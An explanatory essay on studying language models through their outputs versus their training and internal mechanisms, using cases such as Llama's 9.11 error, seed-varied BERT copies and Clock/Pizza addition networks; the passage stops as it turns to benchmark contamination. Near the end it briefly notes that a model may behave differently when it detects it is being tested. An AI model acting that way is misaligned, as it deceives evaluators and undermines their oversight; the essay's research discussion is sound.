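# Studying Language Models Through Their Training and Mechanisms, or Only Through Their Outputs

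## How language models are made, and four questions about their behaviour

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Most of what people know about the models comes from their outputs. Developers and outside testers ask a model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right, or read transcripts to look for problems. *Output-level evaluation* means judging a model only by the text or actions it produces for given inputs, without using its internals or the record of its training.

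Some researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), cognitive science, linguistics and literary theory object that studying only a model's outputs leaves the causes of its behaviour unexplained. A test score shows that a model failed, but they argue that the reasons lie in the text it learned from, the objective it was trained on, the course of its training and the computation it learned to perform, and that each of these needs to be studied directly. Defenders of output-level evaluation answer that a model's behaviour is what affects its users, and that methods for looking inside a model are still new and their results easy to misread. Judging between these positions requires some knowledge of how a model is made.

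### From text to weights

A model reads *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. One common way to build the vocabulary, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. As a result, frequent words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a closely related method keeps "is", "beautiful", "in" and "summer" whole but splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den".

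During training the model works through real text and, at each position, gives some probability to the token that in fact comes next. The *next-token loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over the N tokens of the text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

Suppose a half-trained model, on the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer", gives "is" a probability of 0.5, "beautiful" 0.01 and "in" 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 4.61 and 1.39, and their average is 2.23. More than two thirds of the total comes from "beautiful". If the model had given "beautiful" 0.02 instead, the average would have dropped to 2.00. The formula doesn't measure truth, usefulness or arithmetic. If a falsehood is common in the training text, a model lowers its loss by giving that falsehood a high probability.

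The adjustable numbers are called *weights*, and a fairly small model has eight billion of them. *Gradient descent* adjusts them. For each batch of text, it uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The optimiser (the program that applies the changes) moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch. The weights stay fixed after training. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes from its weights for each input. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass activations through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose "heads" carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

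### Pre-training, post-training and the record they leave

Few developers publish a training run in full, but the Allen Institute for AI did so in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, began with *pre-training*, the long phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of text, here about 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter phases of 100 billion tokens each followed. The first used text chosen to improve the model's code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the second increased the length of text it can handle at once. Everything after that is *post-training*. The team first trained the model to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation), and finally used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer.

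The phases up to the end of long-text training took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Time is a poor measure of influence here, since post-training turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. The phases are also not cleanly separated, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the data before post-training began. A habit that seems to come from post-training may therefore have started earlier.

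A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training. The Olmo team released all of its checkpoints and its data, so outsiders can find out when in training something appeared. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model in four open families. Checkpoints also let researchers compare models trained from the same base. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three separate lines of post-training from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that goes straight to reinforcement learning. Any difference between the resulting models must have arisen during post-training.

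Chance also affects the result. A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce models with different weights and sometimes different behaviour. Researchers can check for this by repeating a run with a new seed, but repeating the 56 days it took to make the large Olmo model would cost about 2.75 million dollars at the rental price its developers assume, so they mostly repeat runs with small models. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists a widely used set of models, for which a Stanford team trained five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium on the same text, each with its own seed.

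A *training force* is anything in this process that shapes the model, such as the objective, the data and their order, the architecture, the optimiser, or the later fine-tuning. A *mechanism* is the computation inside the finished model that turns an input into an output, described well enough to predict how changing a part would change the result.

### One wrong answer, four questions

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, sometimes answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Much stronger models exist now, and the mistake matters here only because researchers have studied it by examining the model's internals.

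**What does the model do, and when?** Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, put the same question to the model in three formats. With a "Q" before the question and an "A" after it, the model was wrong every time. In the official chat format it was wrong in 95 or 100 per cent of trials (the paper gives both figures). In a plain format ending in "Answer:" it was always right. He ran each format a thousand times, but the repetitions are close to a single observation because he had set the model to pick its most probable token at every step. Varying the question is more informative, and the error looks narrow on that test, since only two of five pairs of decimals produced it (9.8 and 9.11, and 10.9 and 10.11).

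A percentage score isn't enough to answer this first question well. When *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) had models compare numbers written in different notations, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named whichever number came second. On a balanced test, a model can score about 50% this way without taking the numbers' sizes into account. Detecting this habit requires looking at the pattern of errors as well as the score.

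**What computation produces the answer?** The way numbers split into tokens, a popular explanation, may well explain part of Llama's error, but it can't explain all of it. According to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), 9.11 often splits into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so the model ends up comparing 11 with 9. But the numbers split the same way in the format where Llama answers correctly. The number 8.12 also splits just like 9.11, yet Llama ranks 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats tested.

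Sandoval took a run that failed and replaced the output of the attention part of layer 10 (of 32) with the corresponding output from a run that succeeded, which corrected the answer. The reverse swap made a correct run go wrong. The same swap at layer 9 or 11 did not repair anything, and swapping whole layers produced gibberish. The two runs don't visibly diverge until layer 25, long after the layer where the swap works, so seeing where an error appears is a poor way to find where it can be stopped.

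This result comes from a single-author preprint, and it is unclear how far to trust it. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11, the other pair with the error. The paper also claims that even-numbered attention heads handle numerical comparison and odd-numbered ones don't, which would be strange, because the numbering of heads is essentially arbitrary. A successful swap shows where something that matters is located, but not how the model uses it to compute the answer. Explaining that requires finding a *circuit*, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

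**How did that computation form in training?** Meta has published both the base and instruct versions of Llama, so a researcher could check whether the error predates post-training, but it has not released the training text or the intermediate checkpoints. With a model like Olmo 3, a researcher could test every checkpoint on both formats, find when the answers start to diverge, and examine the text used in that part of training. If five training runs with different seeds all produced the same error, the data and the objective would be the likely causes, whereas an error in only one run might be an accident of that run.

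**What problem did training shape the model to solve?** Training mostly shaped the model to predict text. In software versions, numbered sections and dates, 9.11 comes after 9.8. A good predictor has to learn this ordering as well as the decimal one, and the format of a prompt might lead it to use the wrong one. Sandoval's experiments don't test this conjecture, but it illustrates what some cognitive scientists call the teleological approach, which is to start from the task a system was built for and work out which mistakes to expect.

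### Marr's levels and Tinbergen's questions

Other sciences have faced questions like these. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed understanding information-processing systems at three levels. The *computational* level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be, the *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementation* level covers how a physical system carries out those steps. One of Marr's examples is a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, which is why the order of the items doesn't change the bill. At the algorithmic level, it might add digits from the right and carry. At the implementation level, it might do this with gears or a chip.

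Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. They start from the computational level because it is the only one where researchers know something for certain, namely the training objective, which people wrote. At the algorithmic level, many of their tools are behavioural experiments borrowed from psychology, such as studying systematic errors or asking a model how similar two colours are. Outputs can therefore be evidence about mechanism, and they are often the only evidence for closed models, whose weights and data the company keeps private. Ku and colleagues also concede that the levels fit language models loosely. Neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind doubt that every behaviour can be explained in terms of function.

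Marr's levels describe a finished system, not how it came to be that way. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize for founding the study of animal behaviour, included that history in his four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops over the animal's life, what function it serves and how it evolved. For example, explaining how a bird learns its song doesn't remove the need to explain how the song evolved in its species.

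| Question | The 9.11 error | Marr | Tinbergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model do, and when? | Wrong in two prompt formats, right in a plain one | The starting point for every level | The starting point for every question |
| What computation produces it? | Attention at layer 10 makes a difference; the procedure is unclear | Algorithmic and implementation | Mechanism |
| How did that computation form? | Open; needs checkpoints and several seeds | No level | Development |
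| What problem did training shape the model to solve? | Predicting text in which 9.11 often follows 9.8 | Computational | Function, in part |

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) brought Tinbergen's scheme to machines. In it, 23 researchers from fields as far apart as robotics and anthropology proposed a new science of how artificial agents behave. Their version of the scheme only partly matches the table. By function they mean whatever makes some machines spread and others vanish, which is a question about markets more than about training objectives. For example, websites tuned to hold attention may outlast websites that aren't. Evolution, in their sense, covers design choices that persist because later designers build on earlier ones. Byte pair encoding, for example, began in 1994 as a way to compress data, and some of the odd ways in which models split up numbers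 come from it.

The machine behaviour proposal also gives the critics less support than it may appear to. Rahwan and colleagues complain that benchmarks serve builders who want higher scores and are poor instruments for scientific observation. But they mostly propose more and better study of behaviour, using randomised experiments and field observation, in groups of machines and among people. They warn that even knowing a system's source code or model structure may not be enough to predict what it will do.

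### Three strengths of one thesis

People who want to look beyond outputs often run together three claims of quite different strength.

The modest claim is that outputs alone cannot establish what caused a behaviour. A single wrong answer about 9.11 fits the token explanation, the layer-10 explanation and several others. But only a few more prompts were needed to show that the token explanation was incomplete, and a defender of output-level study can fairly ask how much more could be learned from further prompts.

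The programme claim adds that training and mechanism deserve their own research programme, with its own methods, data and standards of evidence. This does not follow from the modest claim, because the insides of a model might be as hard to interpret as its outputs. The programme claim therefore also depends on having methods that work. Ku and colleagues support a version of it when they urge researchers to move beyond "purely performance-based evaluations".

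The priority claim is that this programme should come before output-level evaluation. Kendiukhov (2025) comes close to making this claim in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. He calls understanding how capabilities form "perhaps more fundamental" than understanding what they are in a finished model, arguing that analysing a finished model resembles an autopsy, while watching training leaves time to intervene. But the more fundamental explanation may still be less urgent in practice. Someone who must decide next month whether to release a model needs to know what it does, wherever the behaviour came from. Even the Olmo 3 team, who opened their training to inspection more fully than almost anyone, relied on a suite of output tests to guide development of their base model.

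Evidence can therefore support one of these claims without affecting another. If Sandoval's swap replicates, it supports the modest claim, because no list of right and wrong answers would have pointed to layer 10. It also lends a little support to the programme claim, but none to the priority claim, because people found the error by typing in a question and reading the reply.

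## Why the same outputs can come from different causes

Llama's wrong answer about 9.11 fitted several explanations until somebody tried more prompts. This is a case of *underdetermination*, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations. Critics of output-level evaluation think it is the normal condition of anyone who studies a language model only from outside. Their argument has roughly these steps:

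1. Any test covers finitely many inputs.
2. Several different mechanisms can give the same outputs on all of those inputs.
3. Those mechanisms can give different outputs on other inputs.
4. Predicting what the model will do on other inputs, and repairing it when it goes wrong, depends on which mechanism it has.
5. So the outputs on a test do not, by themselves, supply the explanation that prediction and repair require.

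The first step of the argument, that a test covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, is undisputed, but the other steps need more support. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens, and a test covers even less than its size suggests if its questions have leaked into the training text.

### Two rules for choosing a verb

English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Suppose one model has learned this rule, while another has learned to make the verb agree with the nearest noun before it. Both models correctly choose "are" after "The keys" and "is" after "The key to the cabinet". Their choices differ only when the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural, or vice versa.

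If 2 of 100 test sentences are like "The keys to the cabinet", the first model scores 100% and the second 98%. The second model scores 0% on a new set made up entirely of such sentences, although most people would take its 98% as a sign that it has learned agreement and makes occasional mistakes.

A third model follows rule A but makes a random error once in 50 sentences, so it scores about 98% on both sets. On the first test, its results look just like those of the model that follows rule B, but the two models need different fixes. Extra training sentences with a misleading noun before the verb might fix the model that follows rule B, but would do little to reduce random errors.

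In this small case, someone who read the two wrong answers carefully would soon suspect rule B. Rule B is harder to detect when the two rules rarely give different answers. If they differ on only one sentence in 10,000, a random test of 100 sentences will include no such sentence 99% of the time. A tester would need about 30,000 sentences, far fewer than a popular chatbot writes in a day, for a 95% chance of including at least one.

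### Chomsky's review and Block's machine

The argument is older than language models. In 1957 the psychologist B. F. Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, which tried to explain speech through the stimuli people meet and the responses others reinforce. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote a hostile review, *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), which he later said was aimed at behaviourist accounts of the mind in general. He was surprised by how simple a function Skinner expected to find between inputs and outputs, though he did not object to studying them. To predict what a complex organism "(or machine)" will do, he wrote, one would naturally expect to need knowledge of its internal structure as well as of the stimuli. This is the fourth step of the argument, which Chomsky offers as a reasonable expectation, not a proof.

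*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on why AI research should study training, draws on this episode. It compares developers who patch the behaviour of finished models to behaviourists, who shaped behaviour while refusing to theorise about what went on inside. The comparison only partly fits, because Skinner explained speech by the speaker's history of reinforcement, which is closer to studying a model's training than to scoring its outputs. Chomsky's objection therefore also applies to anyone who hopes to explain a model's behaviour by its training history without studying its internal mechanisms.

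The philosopher Ned Block took the argument further by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Rules A and B respond differently to some sentence, but no conversation within the length limit would distinguish this machine from a person. Block held that it still has no intelligence, because it only looks up its replies. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) defends the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this doctrine, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in that processing.

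Someone could agree that the machine isn't intelligent but argue that its behaviour is the reason, since it only recites lines somebody else supplied. Whether or not that is right about intelligence, the example still shows that the same output can have different causes, because a reply can be looked up or worked out.

A more practical objection is that nobody could build a lookup table of all possible conversations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens, and a model with eight billion weights could store only a minute fraction of them. Real models must therefore use a method that needs far less storage. This is a good reason to reject the lookup-table explanation, but it relies on knowing how many weights the model has, which its outputs don't show.

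### Equal scores and different rules in trained models

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran an experiment to see whether trained models really differ in this way. They used BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers usually fine-tuned for one task at a time. They fine-tuned it 100 times to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run began with the same pre-trained weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied.

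On ordinary test questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same label on 93.1% of the questions. The team then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set designed to catch models that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, which fails on a pair like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs of this type, where guessing would be right half the time, the copies scored from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%.

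Even the best copy did only modestly better than guessing, so none had mastered the grammar, but some relied on the shortcut less than others. The copies also scored fairly similarly in five of the six main categories of HANS. Even in the sixth, which includes the swapped pairs, no copy got more than 4% right on misleading passives, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor".

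Luck in the choice of test questions can't explain a spread of 66 points. *On the Variance* gives a sense of how small the ordinary differences between runs are. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), the same size of BERT went through 1,000 fine-tuning runs on a different task, recognising paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of the copies' true error rate was only 0.21 percentage points. The copies in the top 15% on one set of questions beat the average on another set by just 0.09 points, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score was little better than choosing at random. (The larger version of BERT varied about ten times as much, so this calm isn't guaranteed.)

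Evidence also suggests that the 100 copies fall into separate groups. If the loss is pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights, gradient descent moves downhill and may end in one of several valleys. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting the copies by how well they avoid the word-overlap shortcut gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by valley.

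The copies that use the shortcut might just be learning more slowly and still be moving toward the other valley. The essay *Interpretability Creationism* describes a test of this possibility on text classifiers trained with different seeds. As training went on, the most typical classifiers in each group became more strongly connected to their own group, so they were not leaving it.

When a model is trained on natural text, it is hard to know exactly which rules it might be following. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created a task where they knew the possible rules. They trained 270 very small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting.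 All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

The two rules give different answers on strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some models rejected nearly all of these strings, as the nesting rule requires, while others accepted nearly all of them, as counting requires. A small third group accepted a string whenever it began with an opening bracket. That rule would get only about 75% of ordinary strings right, because it accepts half of the bad ones. These models must therefore have done something else on ordinary strings and used the first-bracket rule only on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar data.

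The same team found a similar split among 79 models trained to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules, and some models followed the first while others followed the second. The first rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, which turns "The boy who can swim will wait" into "Can the boy who swim will wait?" The second moves the main clause's auxiliary, which gives the correct question, "Will the boy who can swim wait?"

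Biderman and colleagues cite the work of Li's team as evidence that mechanisms vary between models and that this leads to different behaviour in edge cases. The differences in behaviour are clear, but the causal link is less clear. On ordinary strings, some models had attention heads that tracked the places where a string broke the nesting rule, and these models usually applied that rule to the separating strings. But when Li and colleagues flattened the attention, so that every head attended equally to all earlier tokens, models with the more common type of tracking head got better at applying the nesting rule. Those heads were a good sign that a model would apply the rule, even though they worked against it. Examining the attention heads therefore helped to predict behaviour that the ordinary scores could not have predicted, but it didn't identify what produced that behaviour.

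### Models that agree on every input

All of these models would have given different outputs on the right inputs. Some tasks are small enough for a researcher to try every input, but even then a perfect score may not reveal the mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. They used 59 numbers instead of 12, which makes 3,481 possible sums.

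Many of the trained networks place the numbers around a circle. Some of them then use the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers and reads the answer from the resulting position, much as a person counts three hours on from 10 o'clock. Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply coordinates, which its attention part makes possible.

The others use the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point midway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. Their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, running from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. Instead of multiplication, this method uses absolute values, which feed-forward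 layers compute easily.

The Pizza algorithm has trouble adding two numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. In one network that the team analysed, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and all six together gave it for 100%.

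For a single circle, with w setting the spacing of the numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula does not contain c. It scales the scores of all candidates equally, so unless it is zero, the same candidate wins, and the winning answers alone cannot distinguish the algorithms. The full output scores can, because the factor changes how far ahead the winner is. The score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the two inputs in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that distance matters a lot. Their example networks scored 0.17 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock.

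*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the two algorithms as versions of one more abstract procedure. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders under several divisors. In Marr's terms, the two networks may share an algorithm in outline and differ in the detailed steps, so whether they have the same mechanism depends on how detailed the explanation needs to be. This variety is not limited to addition. The mathematical analysis in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that transformers can perform almost perfectly on certain bracket languages with many different attention patterns.

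Even when two networks behave alike on every input, their internal differences can matter because developers keep changing their models. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a screen of 15 as parents for the next generation. Kumar and colleagues made the second by starting with random weights in a network of the same shape and using gradient descent to train it to copy the skull.

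In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers, and later layers build on it. Changing one weight might open or close the mouth while leaving a recognisable skull. In the copy, no symmetry appears before the output layer, and changing any one weight distorts the picture without producing a meaningful variation of the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because several unconnected pieces do a job that one piece could do, and entangled because features that should vary separately affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as representations that are equivalent when observed but behave differently under intervention.

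The skull is good evidence that networks with identical outputs can respond differently when their weights change. It is weaker evidence about learning, because further training changes many weights at once in a direction chosen to reduce the loss, whereas these tests changed single weights or moved the weights in random directions. For language models, the idea is still a hypothesis based on analogy. If a model used separate machinery for arithmetic in physics and in calculus, teaching it a better method in one subject wouldn't help in the other.

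Kumar and colleagues report a hint of this in GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in three out of three. This is very little data, from an old model, and the difference is itself in the outputs. They accept that such signs become subtle or vanish in larger models, but argue that the fracture may remain underneath. They may be right, but once a model's outputs show no sign of fracture, evidence for it has to come from inside the model.

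### What better tests can settle

Most of these discoveries came from outputs. McCoy and colleagues found the differences between their BERTs by asking them more questions. Li's team found its unexpected third group by looking at answers to unusual strings. Output scores also helped identify the Pizza networks. A defender of output-level evaluation can reasonably conclude that the first test was flawed, rather than output testing in general.

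This reply largely answers a careless version of the argument, because every separating question eliminates candidates. A score of 0% on the new verb sentences, for example, rules out rule A completely. Adversarial testing, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, can find separating questions that nobody had thought of. Output probabilities add detail. A model that gives "are" a probability of 0.51 after "The keys to the cabinet" answers correctly, but it probably follows rule A less firmly than one that gives it 0.99. Better tests can also guide repairs. If nearly all the errors occur on sentences with a misleading noun, a developer can add such sentences to the training data and test again without examining the model's internals.

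But researchers need to know which mechanisms to look for. The designers of HANS already suspected particular shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues could see that the output scores broke the Clock pattern because earlier researchers had taken a network apart and written down the Clock formula. Output scores are useful for choosing between mechanisms on a list, but much of this list came from studying the inside of networks. The list was also incomplete. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged their numbers in circles at all, and the team left the detailed analysis of the others for later.

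A model's failure on a diagnostic test also doesn't show what produced its earlier successes. Li's third group of models don't judge ordinary strings by their first bracket, though their answers on the separating strings alone would suggest that they do. Similarly, in the verb example, rule B predicts a score of 0% on the new sentences, but that score doesn't prove that the model used rule B on the first 100.

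Evidence from inside a model has related problems. Several circuits may fit the same internal measurements, and interventions can mislead. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in their bracket models, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on the separating strings were large. An experimenter who used only ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

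Whether outputs are enough therefore depends on the purpose. Someone whose sentences resemble those in the first test can rely on the 98% result without knowing which rule the model follows. Using the model on unfamiliar sentences requires either tests that distinguish the possible rules or knowledge of the mechanism, and tests for rare or unforeseen cases may not exist yet. If two models give the same output for every input, testing their outputs can't show how differently they will respond to a change in their weights.

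### The training recipe leaves the mechanism open too

The same experiments suggest that knowing the training data, objective and architecture isn't enough to work out a model's mechanism either. The 100 BERTs had all of these in common, along with their pre-trained weights, and still differed widely on swapped subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that pre-training each copy separately would have made them differ even more. They think the loss has many low points that gradient descent could equally well reach, so chance decides which one a run ends at. To reduce the variation, they suggest building stronger preferences for certain rules into the model, or using training data that is consistent with fewer rules.

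The recipe still affects which mechanism a model learns. Li's study included 15 runs for each combination of settings, using five sets of initial weights and three orders of the data. None of the 90 single-layer models learned the nesting rule. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the seed. Weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small, pushed two-layer models towards nesting and models with one or three layers towards counting. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that strengthening attention relative to the feed-forward layers could move networks from Pizza to Clock. A recipe can exclude some mechanisms and make others more likely, but it often doesn't determine which one a particular run will produce.

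Biderman and colleagues, who want a science of training, acknowledge that averaging results over seeds means treating the differences between runs as noise. Whether that is right depends on the question. The failure of all 100 BERTs on misleading passives should be explained by something the runs shared, such as the training data or the pre-trained weights. But what the runs shared cannot explain why one copy got 66% on swapped sentences and another got 0%.

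Li and colleagues expect chance to matter less in larger models, but not to disappear. This is hard to check because almost no one trains the same large model more than once.

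## What the study of outputs can and cannot show

Researchers could fine-tune BERT 100 times, or examine the internals of a network trained to do addition, because these models are small. Outsiders can't do either with closed models, which include the largest commercial ones. They can only send prompts and study the replies.

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) propose treating language models as participants in psychology experiments. They argue that behaviour is what users encounter and what people ultimately care about, and that it is often too complex to predict from current knowledge of weights and activations. Some of the most interesting abilities appear only in models with billions of weights, and behavioural experiments work as well on those models as on small ones.

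Studying outputs also establishes what an account of a mechanism has to explain. Anyone looking for the circuit behind Llama's mistake about 9.11 first needs to know when the mistake occurs. Even *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for looking inside models, accepts that behavioural tests are fast and cheap, and that developers need them to decide which behaviours deserve closer study.

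Machine psychology tries to explain a model's performance, whereas benchmarks only measure it. Researchers look for a prompt for which two hypotheses predict different replies. Small changes in wording can alter a model's reply, so Hagendorff and colleagues recommend testing many versions of each prompt. They also recommend shuffling the order of multiple-choice answers, because some models tend to choose the last one.

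### One decision in three wordings

A *minimal pair* is a pair of prompts that differ in only one respect, so that any systematic difference between the replies must come from that respect. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran an experiment of this type. They gave models the records of patients from an American health survey and asked whether each patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease. Each model received the same decision in three wordings, which in outline were:

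- Order the test if the probability of disease is above 20%.
- Missing a case is four times as bad as testing a healthy patient.
- Ordering the test is a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

All three lead to the same rule. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/5. With a ratio of r in place of 4, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

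Suppose a model puts a patient's probability of disease at 25%. If it consistently orders the test in the first two wordings but declines the bet, the wording must have changed its decision, because the patient and the payoffs were the same. A single pair of replies would not show this, because a model's replies vary from run to run. Smolin and Wilder therefore used 500 patients and estimated the threshold each model was in effect applying.

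In the weaker models, the threshold depended on the wording and was often higher when the prompt described the decision as a bet. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown in detail. The experiment uses only prompts and replies to test the causal hypothesis that calling a decision a bet makes a model more reluctant to act.

It doesn't explain the reluctance. Smolin and Wilder point out that the reluctance could be a form of risk aversion, which would make it reasonable. More prompts could help here too. If a model is averse to risk, for example, larger stakes should make it more reluctant.

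### Beliefs as patterns of behaviour

The kidney experiment treats a model as though it had a belief about each patient. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining a system the *intentional stance*. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves without knowing its program, by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett held that if such predictions work reliably across a wide range of behaviour, the system really does have beliefs, and there is no further inner fact to discover. On this view, evaluations that rely on outputs use the right evidence for what a model believes.

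One danger is that with enough freedom an observer can find beliefs and desires to fit any behaviour at all. Smolin and Wilder guard against this by allowing each model only one number per case, z, which stands for its degree of belief between 0 and 1. The chance that the model acts must rise with z in a simple way:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The constants α and β can differ between questions but not between patients, and β must be positive. One number per patient therefore has to account for the replies to 16 questions: 13 decisions, a numerical probability and two ratings on a five-point scale.

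The researchers inferred z from some of a model's replies and used it to predict the others. Besides the kidney patients, they used the results of social science experiments and games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even when the researchers had fitted the formula using different wordings and subjects.

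This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how these models behave on decisions of this kind. It has little bearing on how they reach those decisions. The Clock and Pizza networks both answer that 10 + 3 = 1, so on Dennett's view they could share that belief while computing the answer differently. Smolin and Wilder argue that behavioural work can specify what researchers should look for inside a model, but they do not claim that it reveals the mechanism. They also accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

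A model's beliefs can depend on the reasoning it has just written as well as on its weights. In one experiment, researchers had two models write out their reasoning about a case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A belief inferred from one conversation may therefore not carry over to another.

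### Questions the model has already seen

Most public claims about models rest on benchmark scores, not on experiments like these. A score may not reflect a model's ability if the questions were in its training data, the marking is wrong, the test measures something other than the ability it is named after, or the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects, shows two of these failures. A model receives a description of a fault and must change the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

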